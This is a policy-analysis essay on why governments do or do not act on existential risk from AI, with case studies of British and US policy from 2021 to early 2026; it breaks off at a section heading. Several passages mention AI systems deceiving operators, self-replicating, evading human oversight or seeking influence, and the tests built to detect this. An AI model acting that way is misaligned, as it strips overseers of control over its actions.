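# How national governments' political priorities decide whether existential risk from AI gets policy attention

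## Existential risk, policy attention and what leaders can decide

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. Some researchers and officials think the danger justifies government action, while others think it is remote or a distraction from harms AI already causes. Governments also disagree, and a government's position can change within a couple of years. One explanation is that leaders act on the risk when it serves goals they already have, such as security, growth, technological leadership or political control. Testing that explanation requires clear definitions, a way to measure what governments do, and an account of how any problem gets the attention of top leaders.

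### The risks, and why experts disagree

Catastrophic risk is a wider term than existential risk. It covers harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties, that need not threaten humanity's survival. Writers set the threshold at very different levels. Peter Taylor's chapter on insurance in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) mentions a US insurance service that calls any loss above $5 million a catastrophe, and a World Economic Forum list whose most severe class began at a million deaths or $1 trillion in losses. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, an essay on US spending, reserves "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people. The distinction between catastrophic and existential risk matters for AI because a government can prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered pathogens without taking any view on human extinction.

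Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It is one way an existential catastrophe could happen, but a small loss of control need not cause one. For example, people might lose control of one system for a day and then regain it.

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rest on arguments, because there are no past cases to count. These arguments concern whether a system more capable than people would pursue its own goals, whether its developers could correct it in time, and how soon anyone could build it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one prominent text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, argues that a misaligned superintelligence would disempower or wipe out humanity, and it wants an internationally coordinated halt or strict limits.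 The investor Marc Andreessen holds that more technology can solve every material problem, so he sees regulation as the danger. The Distributed AI Research Institute rejects both visions of the future and asks who controls the technology now and whom it hurts. One text per camp is a small sample, and many researchers belong to none of the three. Still, the comparison shows that the camps disagree about more than the probability of extinction. A government that adopts one camp's view of the danger tends to adopt its remedies too.

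### Four steps of policy attention

Policy attention is what a government does about a problem. It has four steps: official statements, dedicated institutions, money and binding duties.

| Step | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Official statements | A speech, strategy or declaration that names existential risk or loss of control | General praise for "safe" or "trustworthy" AI |
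| Dedicated institutions | A body with staff and a mandate to study or reduce the risk | An AI office with no such task |
| Money | Spending on research, testing or preparedness for the risk | The government's whole AI budget |
| Binding duties | A legal obligation on developers, with a penalty for breach | Voluntary commitments |

A government can make strong statements about existential risk from AI while giving it only a small institution, little money and no binding rules. In an invented country, Norland, the prime minister tells the United Nations that AI could end the human species, signs two international declarations and repeats the warning when parliament opens. The science ministry sets up an AI risk office with twelve staff. The office receives 4 million of the 800 million that Norland spends on AI each year, and the rest goes to computing centres and training courses. No law requires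 developers to test a model, report an accident or delay a release. Three companies voluntarily let the office examine their models, and any of them could stop at any time.

People who study policymaking would say that the risk has reached Norland's agenda but has not led to the adoption of a policy. Agenda-setting determines which problems get serious attention from decision-makers. Adoption comes later and, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), requires one idea to beat its competitors and become formal public policy.

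A leader's silence also does not prove that a government is doing nothing. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports the case of an advocate who persuaded a senior aide to a member of the US Congress. Together they made a small change to the wording of a directive, and a significant sum went to ethics research relevant to catastrophic risk. By the advocate's account, the member neither understood the issue nor cared about it. The four steps also do not show whether a policy works, since an office can sit idle and a regulator can fail to enforce a duty.

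### Three theories of how problems gain attention

The political scientist John Kingdon studied the US federal government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), interviewing more than 240 participants, mostly in transport and health policy, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. He started from a 1972 model of decision-making in universities, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice each move independently. In a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon notes that people promote solutions out of self-interest, to keep a job or enlarge their unit, whether or not a problem requires them.

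Kingdon simplified government policymaking to three streams. The problem stream contains conditions that people want something done about, the policy stream contains proposals that specialists have worked out, and the politics stream contains elections, changes of administration and shifts in public mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics coincide, and "policy entrepreneurs" are the people who use it to join the three streams. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close before anyone uses them, because attention has moved to another problem. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as suited to ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way, as they can with AI risk.

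Perry and Uuk (2019) applied the framework to AI in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*. They list conditions that turn a state of affairs into a policy problem: the public finds it intolerable, government can do something about it, and people regard it as government's business. Existential risk from AI meets these conditions poorly, since nobody has yet suffered the harm and experts dispute the remedies. Kingdon's theory therefore predicts that attention will come in short bursts, when a startling event occurs under a receptive leader, and that governments will then adopt whatever proposals are ready. It also predicts that a new leader can close this policy window even if the danger hasn't changed. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone therefore recommends writing blueprints now for regulation that has no chance of passing today. The theory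 is easier to apply in hindsight than to use for prediction, because once a law has passed, anyone can find a window that opened before it.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tracked attention to public issues over decades. Baumgartner's *Agendas and Instability proposal* lists their sources, including the *New York Times*, congressional records, an encyclopedia of associations, stock indices and "reality checks", meaning data on how bad the underlying problem was. They describe a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium, in which sudden large changes interrupt long stretches of small ones. While outsiders regard an issue as technical, a small circle of officials, experts and firms can control it, an arrangement known as a policy monopoly. Once somebody ties the issue to the big political questions of the day, other institutions claim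 a role in it, and each newcomer attracts more. The agencies and programmes created during such a burst tend to outlast it.

For AI risk, punctuated equilibrium predicts years in which a science or digital ministry quietly handles AI as a matter of innovation, followed by an abrupt jump in attention when presidents, legislatures and security agencies all take it up at once. It also predicts that the jump leaves institutions behind. If a government stops talking about the risk but keeps paying for the body that tests AI models, Baumgartner and Jones explain that better than Kingdon does. It is hard to say whether a jump in attention followed a jump in danger, because there is no agreed yearly measure of how dangerous AI systems are.

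Securitisation means presenting an issue as an existential threat to something with a claim to survive, called the "referent object", to justify emergency measures outside normal political procedure. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory. A speech presenting an issue this way is only a "securitising move". Securitisation succeeds when the audience accepts it.

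Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde use "existential threat" to mean a threat to the survival of the referent object, which is usually a state or a nation. A rival's lead in AI could be an existential threat in their sense without posing an existential risk to humanity. They also observed that limited groups such as states and nations serve as referent objects more readily than humankind does. Their theory thus predicts that governments will take fast and unusual action on AI, with security agencies in charge, when leaders can describe it as a danger to the country. It also predicts that loss of control will get attention mainly where it fits a national-security case. The same logic can also work against caution, because the emergency response to falling behind a rival is to build faster.

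### Why governments neglect rare, severe and shared risks

Richard Posner, then a US appeals judge, offered reasons why so large a danger should need a window or an emergency to get attention in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) and several shorter pieces. His cases were asteroids, particle accelerators, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Parson (2007) notes in *The Big One*, a review of the book, that Posner set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they were decades of scientific work away. Most of Posner's reasons still apply to AI.

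Some obstacles to policy attention are psychological. Posner uses the term "imagination cost" for the mental effort of thinking seriously about a hazard that people have little recent experience of. Such hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously", he said at a 2005 seminar described in RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005). Wishful thinking is another obstacle. In *Economics, Politics, and Psychology*, Posner (2005) complains of people who reasoned that because the swine-flu pandemic feared in 1976 never came, no flu pandemic ever would. People could make the same mistake about AI warnings each time a new model comes out and nothing terrible happens. In Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, Posner argues that people tend to write off low probabilities, which weakens political support for paying for precautions.

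Short terms of office give politicians less reason to prepare for existential risk. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 63 percent over a century, just under 10 percent over ten years and about 4 percent over a four-year term. A politician who prepares takes on the burden now and will probably have left office before anyone needs the preparation. Officials also have more issues than they can attend to, so they ignore any that fall below a high threshold. Short terms discourage preparation less if the danger is close, because a leader who expects dangerous AI within the current term has a career reason to act.

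When a risk is global, Posner argues in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, many governments will wait for larger and richer countries to pay, and those countries may hold back to avoid rewarding the waiting. In weighing US spending against a biological attack, he himself leaves out deaths abroad because the purpose of the money is to protect Americans. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people pays to reduce the risk of human extinction, 95 percent of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. If it restrains its own AI companies to do so, it may also give a competitor an advantage.

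Posner's rough test for neglect divides what a government spends each year to prevent a disaster (C) by the loss the disaster would cause (L). The result, P = C/L, is the annual probability that the spending implies. In Parson's asteroid example, the United States was spending about $4 million a year. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss that Posner values at $3 quadrillion, so the spending implied odds of roughly 1 in 800 million. The estimated odds were about 1 in 250,000, some three thousand times higher. Parson accepts that this gap calls for more effort but doubts the method, because it ignores how much extra spending would reduce the risk. If no available measure can lower the probability of a disaster, the right amount to spend on prevention is zero. Posner calls the result only a clue. The test helps little with AI, because experts disagree about both the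 probability of disaster and how far spending would reduce it.

In the lecture behind CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener used that phrase for a general problem: societies can't learn from experience in time to manage a catastrophe that happens once or never. They can learn to manage a shared pasture or fishery because overuse hurts them repeatedly until they cooperate.

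Between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people concerned with AI or biotechnology policy, including officials of the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several described incentives that favour the short term and institutions that change only after a disaster. One predicted, in late 2019, that preparation for pandemics would follow the pattern of US homeland security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another blamed lack of time and compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". The sample is small and came through personal contacts, so it cannot show whether bad incentives or lack of time is the more common cause of neglect. The difference matters because a well-placed adviser may be enough to end neglect that comes from overload, while bad incentives are harder to shift and somebody powerful has to want to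 change them.

Posner's reasons apply to nearly every government nearly all of the time. They therefore explain why neglect is normal, but not why one government acts while its neighbour does not, or why a government acts one year and stops the next. Explaining these differences requires a factor that varies, such as leaders' priorities.

### What a leader can decide

A political priority has an effect only through decisions the leader controls. Choosing the lead ministry is probably the most underrated of these. A security ministry will focus its policy on attackers, an economy ministry on growth and a science ministry on research funding. In an example Perry and Uuk give from outside AI, officials who treat access for disabled people as a transport problem buy some special vans, but they may have to refit every bus and subway if they treat it as a civil rights issue.

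Advisers decide much of what an overloaded leader hears about. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said that an individual can rarely make a difference once political positions have hardened. If so, the people a leader appoints before then would have more influence than those who arrive later.

Budgets pay for the staff and equipment a priority needs, though in most democracies the legislature must approve the money. It is hard to persuade a finance ministry to fund preparedness. Another interviewee said treasury officials ask what the return on the investment will be, and the return on preparedness is invisible if the disaster never happens. Requests for this kind of funding therefore need backing from senior leaders.

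Executive orders can direct a government's own agencies within days, but a successor can revoke them with a signature. A statute is harder to undo, but it takes longer and needs a majority. Perry and Uuk borrow a typology from the political scientist Theodore Lowi that helps explain which measures meet resistance. Creating an agency alters the machinery of government, and a research grant benefits one group without an obvious loser. A duty on companies restricts them, and they will fight it. This suggests that a leader acting almost alone can supply statements, an office and some money, while binding duties involve legislators and industry. Norland's record may be the result of a leader who is sincere but weak, or of one who is insincere.

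Summit themes are the easiest for leaders to change, because the host chooses the title, the agenda and much of the guest list. Whittlestone's example is the series that began as Britain's "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023 and became the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in early 2025. She suggests that changes of government, other urgent business and a stronger sense of competition may have contributed to the wider loss of interest. A new summit title may or may not come with changes in funding and law.

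Leaders can also support policies that reduce existential risk from AI without caring about that risk. Whittlestone recommends proposals that reduce AI risk and genuinely help with another government goal. For example, a body that tests AI models can warn a leader focused on security about foreign threats and show a leader focused on growth where the technology is heading. A record of leaders' actions should therefore list their motives separately.

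### Three comparisons that can show an effect

To find out whether leaders' priorities matter, one has to hold other things still while the priorities change. History seldom allows that cleanly.

Comparing one country under successive leaders keeps the constitution, the civil service and most of the companies the same, so a policy shift soon after a handover suggests that the new leader caused it. But the leader may be responding to more capable AI or a recent accident. Voters' priorities may also have changed first, leading them to choose a leader who would act on them. The same election can also give another party control of the legislature. Timing matters too, because the four steps move at different speeds. Speeches change in a week, while a predecessor's budget may keep an office open for another year, so a comparison made too early will give too much weight to changes in speeches and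 miss later changes in funding.

Comparing one leader's policy before and after an event holds the leader constant, so a change suggests that the event mattered, but the cause can still be hard to identify, as bird flu shows. Scientists detected the strain in 1997, and by Posner's account the US government did very little for eight years. In late 2005 the president announced a $7.1 billion programme. By then the virus had infected some 150 million birds and killed about half of the hundred-odd people known to have caught it. Hurricane Katrina had also just exposed how badly the government prepared for disasters. The spread of the virus, the hurricane or both could have prompted the funding. Officials may also use an event to advance a plan they already had ready, as Kingdon would expect. The most common error is to look only at events that led to action. The comparison also needs alarming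 events that led to no action, because without them every event will look decisive.

Comparing countries that face the same event rules out the event as an explanation for their differences, but it leaves many explanations besides their leaders. Some countries are home to frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that build the most capable AI models, while others only buy from them, so a warning about AI threatens a domestic industry only in some countries. Posner points out that even well-governed poor countries spend less per head on avoiding disasters than rich ones do, so a low budget need not reflect a leader's indifference. Governments also copy one another, which can make leaders with different aims look alike, and they wait for one another to act. A small state that does nothing after a frightening AI incident may have a leader who is very worried but expects the United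 States to pay for a response.

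## The risk reaches heads of government, 2021 to mid-2024

On 22 September 2021, while Boris Johnson was prime minister, the UK government released its *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower". Most of it dealt with research, skills, health care and public purchasing, but a few paragraphs near the end dealt with the long-term risk that AI could go badly wrong. This was two years before a British prime minister quoted a warning about human extinction.

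### What Britain wrote in 2021

In those paragraphs, ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence means a system that can match people across most intellectual work, and a non-aligned one would pursue goals its developers did not intend. The next lines covered deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on infrastructure. The governance chapter of the UK government's *National AI Strategy* ends with ten actions. The ninth was for officials to assess long-term AI safety across government, and the tenth was for them to work with "national security, defence, and leading researchers" to learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. Neither action came with money, a deadline or a new body.

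Ministers also promised to treat AI as "a top-level security issue", and there were practical reasons to choose that language. Security departments already had staff with security clearance, budgets for threats that may never arrive, and legal powers. The National Security and Investment Act, for example, lets ministers block takeovers on security grounds, and the strategy lists it among the tools for managing AI risk. A nation is also easier to present as threatened than humankind is, as Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde observed.

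The security framing suited only one of the two risks ministers described. They wrote about "bad actors" and unsafe future versions of the technology in the same sentence, but screening investors does nothing about a system that escapes its developer's control.

The strategy also set out an approach to regulation that Britain followed for years. In 2018 the government had agreed with the House of Lords that a blanket AI law would be inappropriate and that existing regulators should handle AI in their own sectors. The 2021 strategy reopened the question but presented departure from the European Union as an opportunity for "pro-innovation" rules. Ministers promised a white paper, a formal statement of policy, for early 2022. It came out in March 2023 and treated existential risk as high impact but low probability.

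### From an open letter to Downing Street

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Its popularity revived a once-niche belief that AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023). In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not stop, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Many people in the industry dismissed the idea as unenforceable, and the laboratories carried on.

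Governments started talking to the AI laboratories instead. US Vice President Kamala Harris met several of their chief executives at the White House on 4 May 2023. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) reports that they discussed safe development and the right approach to governance. The risks they discussed ranged from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", according to a Reuters report in the Inquirer, *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023).

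TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from polite talk about economic opportunity to the dangers of AI. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published that declaration on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Either Sunak knew about it in advance or the two sources confused separate conversations.

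The declaration was a single sentence calling the mitigation of extinction risk from AI "a global priority". All three of Sunak's visitors signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. It was much less demanding than the March letter. It included no pause, deadline or policy, so a politician could endorse it without committing to anything. Ministers can ignore worried academics fairly easily, but now the people selling the technology were warning that it might be lethal. Some critics suspected a sales technique, but Sunak argued in October that leaders had to act because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks".

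On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. According to TIME, his staff had not yet worked out what the phrase meant.

### Why Sunak took the issue up

Sunak (2023) set out his own reasons in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. He placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", conceded that some experts think it will never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. His argument rested on the size of the possible harm and on who was able to judge it. He said the companies were the only ones testing their models, were competing to build the best ones quickest, and did not always understand what the models might become able to do. He argued that only a government could properly assess the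 risks to national security.

There is some reason to believe he meant it. He published the government's risk analysis the same day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and called this a highly unusual step. If he had only wanted to win over technology investors, he could have given an easier speech.

Sunak's advisers were pushing in the same direction. Matt Clifford, a science adviser who also chaired a new government research agency, warned in June 2023 that there were "two years to save the world" from AI, according to Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023). Spiked is hostile to such warnings, and the phrase is as likely to be a headline writer's as Clifford's. Still, the warning made the front page of *The Times*, and Sunak voiced similar concerns that autumn. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly criticised the race towards superhuman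 AI, became chair of the government's new AI taskforce. But Sunak's government chose these advisers, so their influence is hard to separate from his own interests.

Britain's place in the world after Brexit also mattered. In their joint statement in May, Sunak and the three executives described Britain as "well-placed to lead the international discussion" on guardrails, as EM360Tech reported. Two days later he met the head of Google's parent company. The UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) says they discussed growth and Britain as "a science and technology superpower". The planned summit was part of an effort to put Britain at the forefront of AI, according to Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. The European Union was already writing its AI Act and the United States had most of the companies, but nobody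 had yet claimed the role of testing frontier models for the world. In his October speech, Sunak predicted that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment.

The wish for a global role can't explain the timing, however. British ministers had wanted to lead on AI since at least 2021, but for most of that time they did very little about long-term risk. Sunak's own government published the white paper of March 2023. The chair of a UK parliamentary committee later asked Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, whether the government had shifted to "safety first" after the white paper. Camrose acknowledged a shift and conceded that the paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but he denied that its content had.

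Between March and October 2023 Britain kept the same prime minister, governing party and economic ambitions, yet its emphasis changed sharply. Priorities that stayed the same cannot explain that change alone. More capable models, companies' warnings and persuasive advisers probably explain why it happened when it did. Sunak's priorities better explain his decisions to hold a summit and build a research institute, which raised Britain's standing and put almost no burden on its technology industry.

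### A testing institute without legal powers

The taskforce that Sunak announced in April 2023 worked on AI safety, but according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it also had to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own capabilities. In November, ministers moved those two jobs to the science department and made the safety team a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

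The institute's job was to test advanced models, research safety and pass information between companies and governments. Its first tests examined whether models could help criminals and weapon-makers or harm society, how strong their safeguards were, and whether people could lose control of them. The tests for loss of control checked whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt when people tried to intervene. Ministers added that the institute might track whether AI systems could help build more powerful ones. That put recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement, within the remit of a government office.

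The founding budget was £100 million, which ministers described as more than any other country spent on AI safety. They also promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. For comparison, the government planned to spend £20 billion on research and development the following year. In the October speech, Sunak also announced almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and another £100 million for using AI to develop medical treatments.

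The institute had no legal powers, and companies shared their models voluntarily. It was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. Sunak defended this as a principle, saying Britain would not "rush to regulate" because ministers could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The argument has some merit, since a bad early law might have fixed the wrong tests in place. But it could also justify delaying regulation indefinitely, because the technology keeps changing and there will always be something ministers do not fully understand.

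Because access was voluntary, the companies could refuse what British officials asked for in the first negotiations. The officials wanted the models' weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused, and TIME reports that officials privately came to regard the request as a mistake. The two sides settled on testing through an ordinary chat interface. The companies agreed not to log the tests, so that nobody could tune a model to pass them, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. To test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they asked it about a harmless one that required similar skills to make.

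By late 2024 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. It often kept its results and any response from the companies secret. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out all the risks. The institute had no way to make a company fix any dangers it found.

### Biden's order and its Cold War statute

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the British summit opened. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models".

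The order defines such a model as a broad, general-purpose one that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
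- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

The third example is loss of control, which the order lists as another dangerous capability that a product might have, without describing it as a danger to humanity.

Officials cannot easily tell in advance which models will have these abilities, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could write better criteria. A company had to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetical steps). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster needs 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the threshold for a model. Real training runs take longer because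 they use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, but a cluster covered by the rule could still produce a reportable model within weeks.

Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who owned the weights, how they protected both from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system do harm. Until official guidance on testing existed, those results had to include any tests of whether a model could replicate itself. The order set no fine, but the 1950 Act makes it a crime to withhold information that the government properly demands under it. Nothing in the reporting section let an official delay or forbid a release, even if a company reported an alarming result.

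The choice of statute shaped the policy. Critics at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted that worries about discrimination and lost jobs had helped to drive the order, while its testing and reporting duties rested on a law for national defence. Because Biden was acting without Congress, he could impose a duty on developers only where he could describe the danger as a matter of defence. The order gave loss of control a legal basis by listing it alongside bioweapons and cyberattacks. The Commerce Department was to set the permanent thresholds in consultation with the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the head of the intelligence agencies. This use of defence powers is close to what securitisation theory predicts, though an ordinary reporting rule is mild for an emergency measure.

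Rivalry with China is most visible in the provisions on cloud computing. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from an American data centre. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud providers would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, and make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. These clauses don't name any country, and their legal basis is an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. They do little about an American model that escapes American control. The duty to report safety tests would have made sense even if China had no AI industry. Protecting model weights helped with both safety and the rivalry with China, since a thief could be a terrorist or a rival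 state.

Advisers were at work in Washington too. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* claims that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation also funded by Open Philanthropy, heavily shaped Biden's order. If so, people worried about extinction got their concern into the order by writing about weapons and hacking, which a president could act on.

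### What governments signed at Bletchley Park

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

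The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the Bletchley Declaration. One reader quoted in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover. According to Milligan and Deutsch, a draft of 16 October had gone further, describing AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final version dropped this language and described the problem as a mismatch between a system and its designers' intentions. The softer wording made it easier for 28 countries with different views of the danger to sign.

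They also signed because the text required little of them. Governments could classify risks according to "national circumstances" and should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Perrigo reports that officials did not try to agree on enforceable limits. Sunak's main announcement was that AI companies would give governments early access to their models for safety testing, but he did not explain how this differed from the promise he had announced in June. The summit's more lasting result was a report on the state of the science, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and the new institute as secretariat.

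Signing the declaration required no concessions from the United States and gave it international visibility. Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute in London on the opening day, just after Biden's order, and the two moves threatened to overshadow the host. Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, denied any rivalry, telling TIME that the event was "about sharing". The declaration endorsed the approach Washington was already taking, in which developers were responsible for testing their own models and governments built the capacity to check them. Biden's order had also committed the United States to promoting safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", and at Bletchley he could do that without giving up any of the controls on chips.

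China gained recognition as a leading AI power when Sunak defended its invitation against critics, arguing that no serious strategy for AI could ignore any such power. Signing alongside the United States also showed that China still had a say in the rules, even though its companies could no longer buy the best American chips. The declaration supported development and left countries free to follow their own legal frameworks, which Beijing could use at home and with poorer countries. China already had rules for generative AI, and the declaration did not require it to change them. These motives are inferred from the declaration's text and timing, and a shared worry about uncontrolled AI would also explain why both governments signed.

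### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics complained throughout 2023 that leaders were focusing on the wrong danger. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' view that the government was giving too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harm that AI was already causing. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), engineering professor Lionel Tarassenko argued that extrapolation is so inexact that its results are often no better than random. He therefore doubted that thinking about long-term risk would achieve much.

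Others objected to who benefited. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that the industry had captured the conversation and would end up with regulation that entrenched its position. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil-society delegates came from Britain and the United States. The dispute has continued since the summit. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve consideration but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus, and complains that the movements promoting that focus receive outsized resources.

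However, the documents do not show much crowding out. Biden opened his order with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, and most of its eight guiding principles concern competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The British institute's remit included bias and harm to democracy. The Bletchley signatories addressed housing, jobs and justice before frontier AI. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a line-by-line study of eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, found that they prioritise societal concerns. Kak herself welcomed what looked like a late change in the summit's scope to include nearer-term risks. That may mean the critics were right about the original plan and that their complaints worked.

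Existing laws and regulators also covered present harms. In 2023, British data-protection, equality and competition authorities could act against a discriminatory algorithm, and so could US agencies enforcing consumer and civil-rights law. No authority had comparable powers over a model that might deceive its operators.

Counting topics in documents cannot settle whether frontier risk crowded out present harms, though. A head of government has limited time, and Sunak spent some of his on frontier risk, a subject on which the companies were the main experts. To show that present harms lost out, critics would need evidence that the summit caused a regulator to lose money or ministers to drop a bill. In Britain, the government's presumption against new regulation held back law on both present harms and frontier risk. The critics' complaint about influence is stronger than their complaint about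 crowding out, because companies did help to decide how Britain would test them.

### Britain and the United States on the four steps

By mid-2024 both governments had acted on every step except one, on which Britain had done nothing. Both were also concerned about other risks, so the budgets below cover more than loss of control.

| Step | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Official statements | Strong. The prime minister quoted the extinction warning and named loss of control. | Partial. The order named evasion of human control as a security risk. |
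| Dedicated institutions | Strong. The AI Safety Institute tested for loss of control. | Partial. A newer, smaller safety institute sat within the federal standards agency. |
| Money | Moderate. £100 million to start, with a conditional promise of yearly funding to 2030. | Weak. The institute had roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's budget, by TIME's estimate. |
| Binding duties | None. Companies gave access voluntarily. | Partial. Developers above the computing threshold had to report, but could still release. |

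The US score for binding duties is generous. By most estimates GPT-4 fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule was aimed at future models. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* called the extent of the order's implementation "opaque". The policy database AGORA, in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classes the order as applying mainly to government.

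Britain's record closely resembles that of the fictional Norland, but Sunak was not a weak or insincere leader. His party had a majority in the House of Commons, so he could have proposed a bill requiring companies to submit models for testing. He chose not to because he favoured innovation over compulsion by default, though he took the risk seriously enough to fund research on it. Biden required more than Sunak did, though he said less about humanity's survival. But he acted by executive order, which his successor rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

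## Washington and London put competition and growth first, mid-2024 to early 2026

Keir Starmer's Labour Party won the British general election of 4 July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025. Starmer had promised tighter rules for the most powerful AI models than Sunak had proposed, while Trump had promised to scrap the few rules Biden had made. Yet by early 2026 neither country had a national law requiring developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and both had removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes.

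### One item on a list of 78

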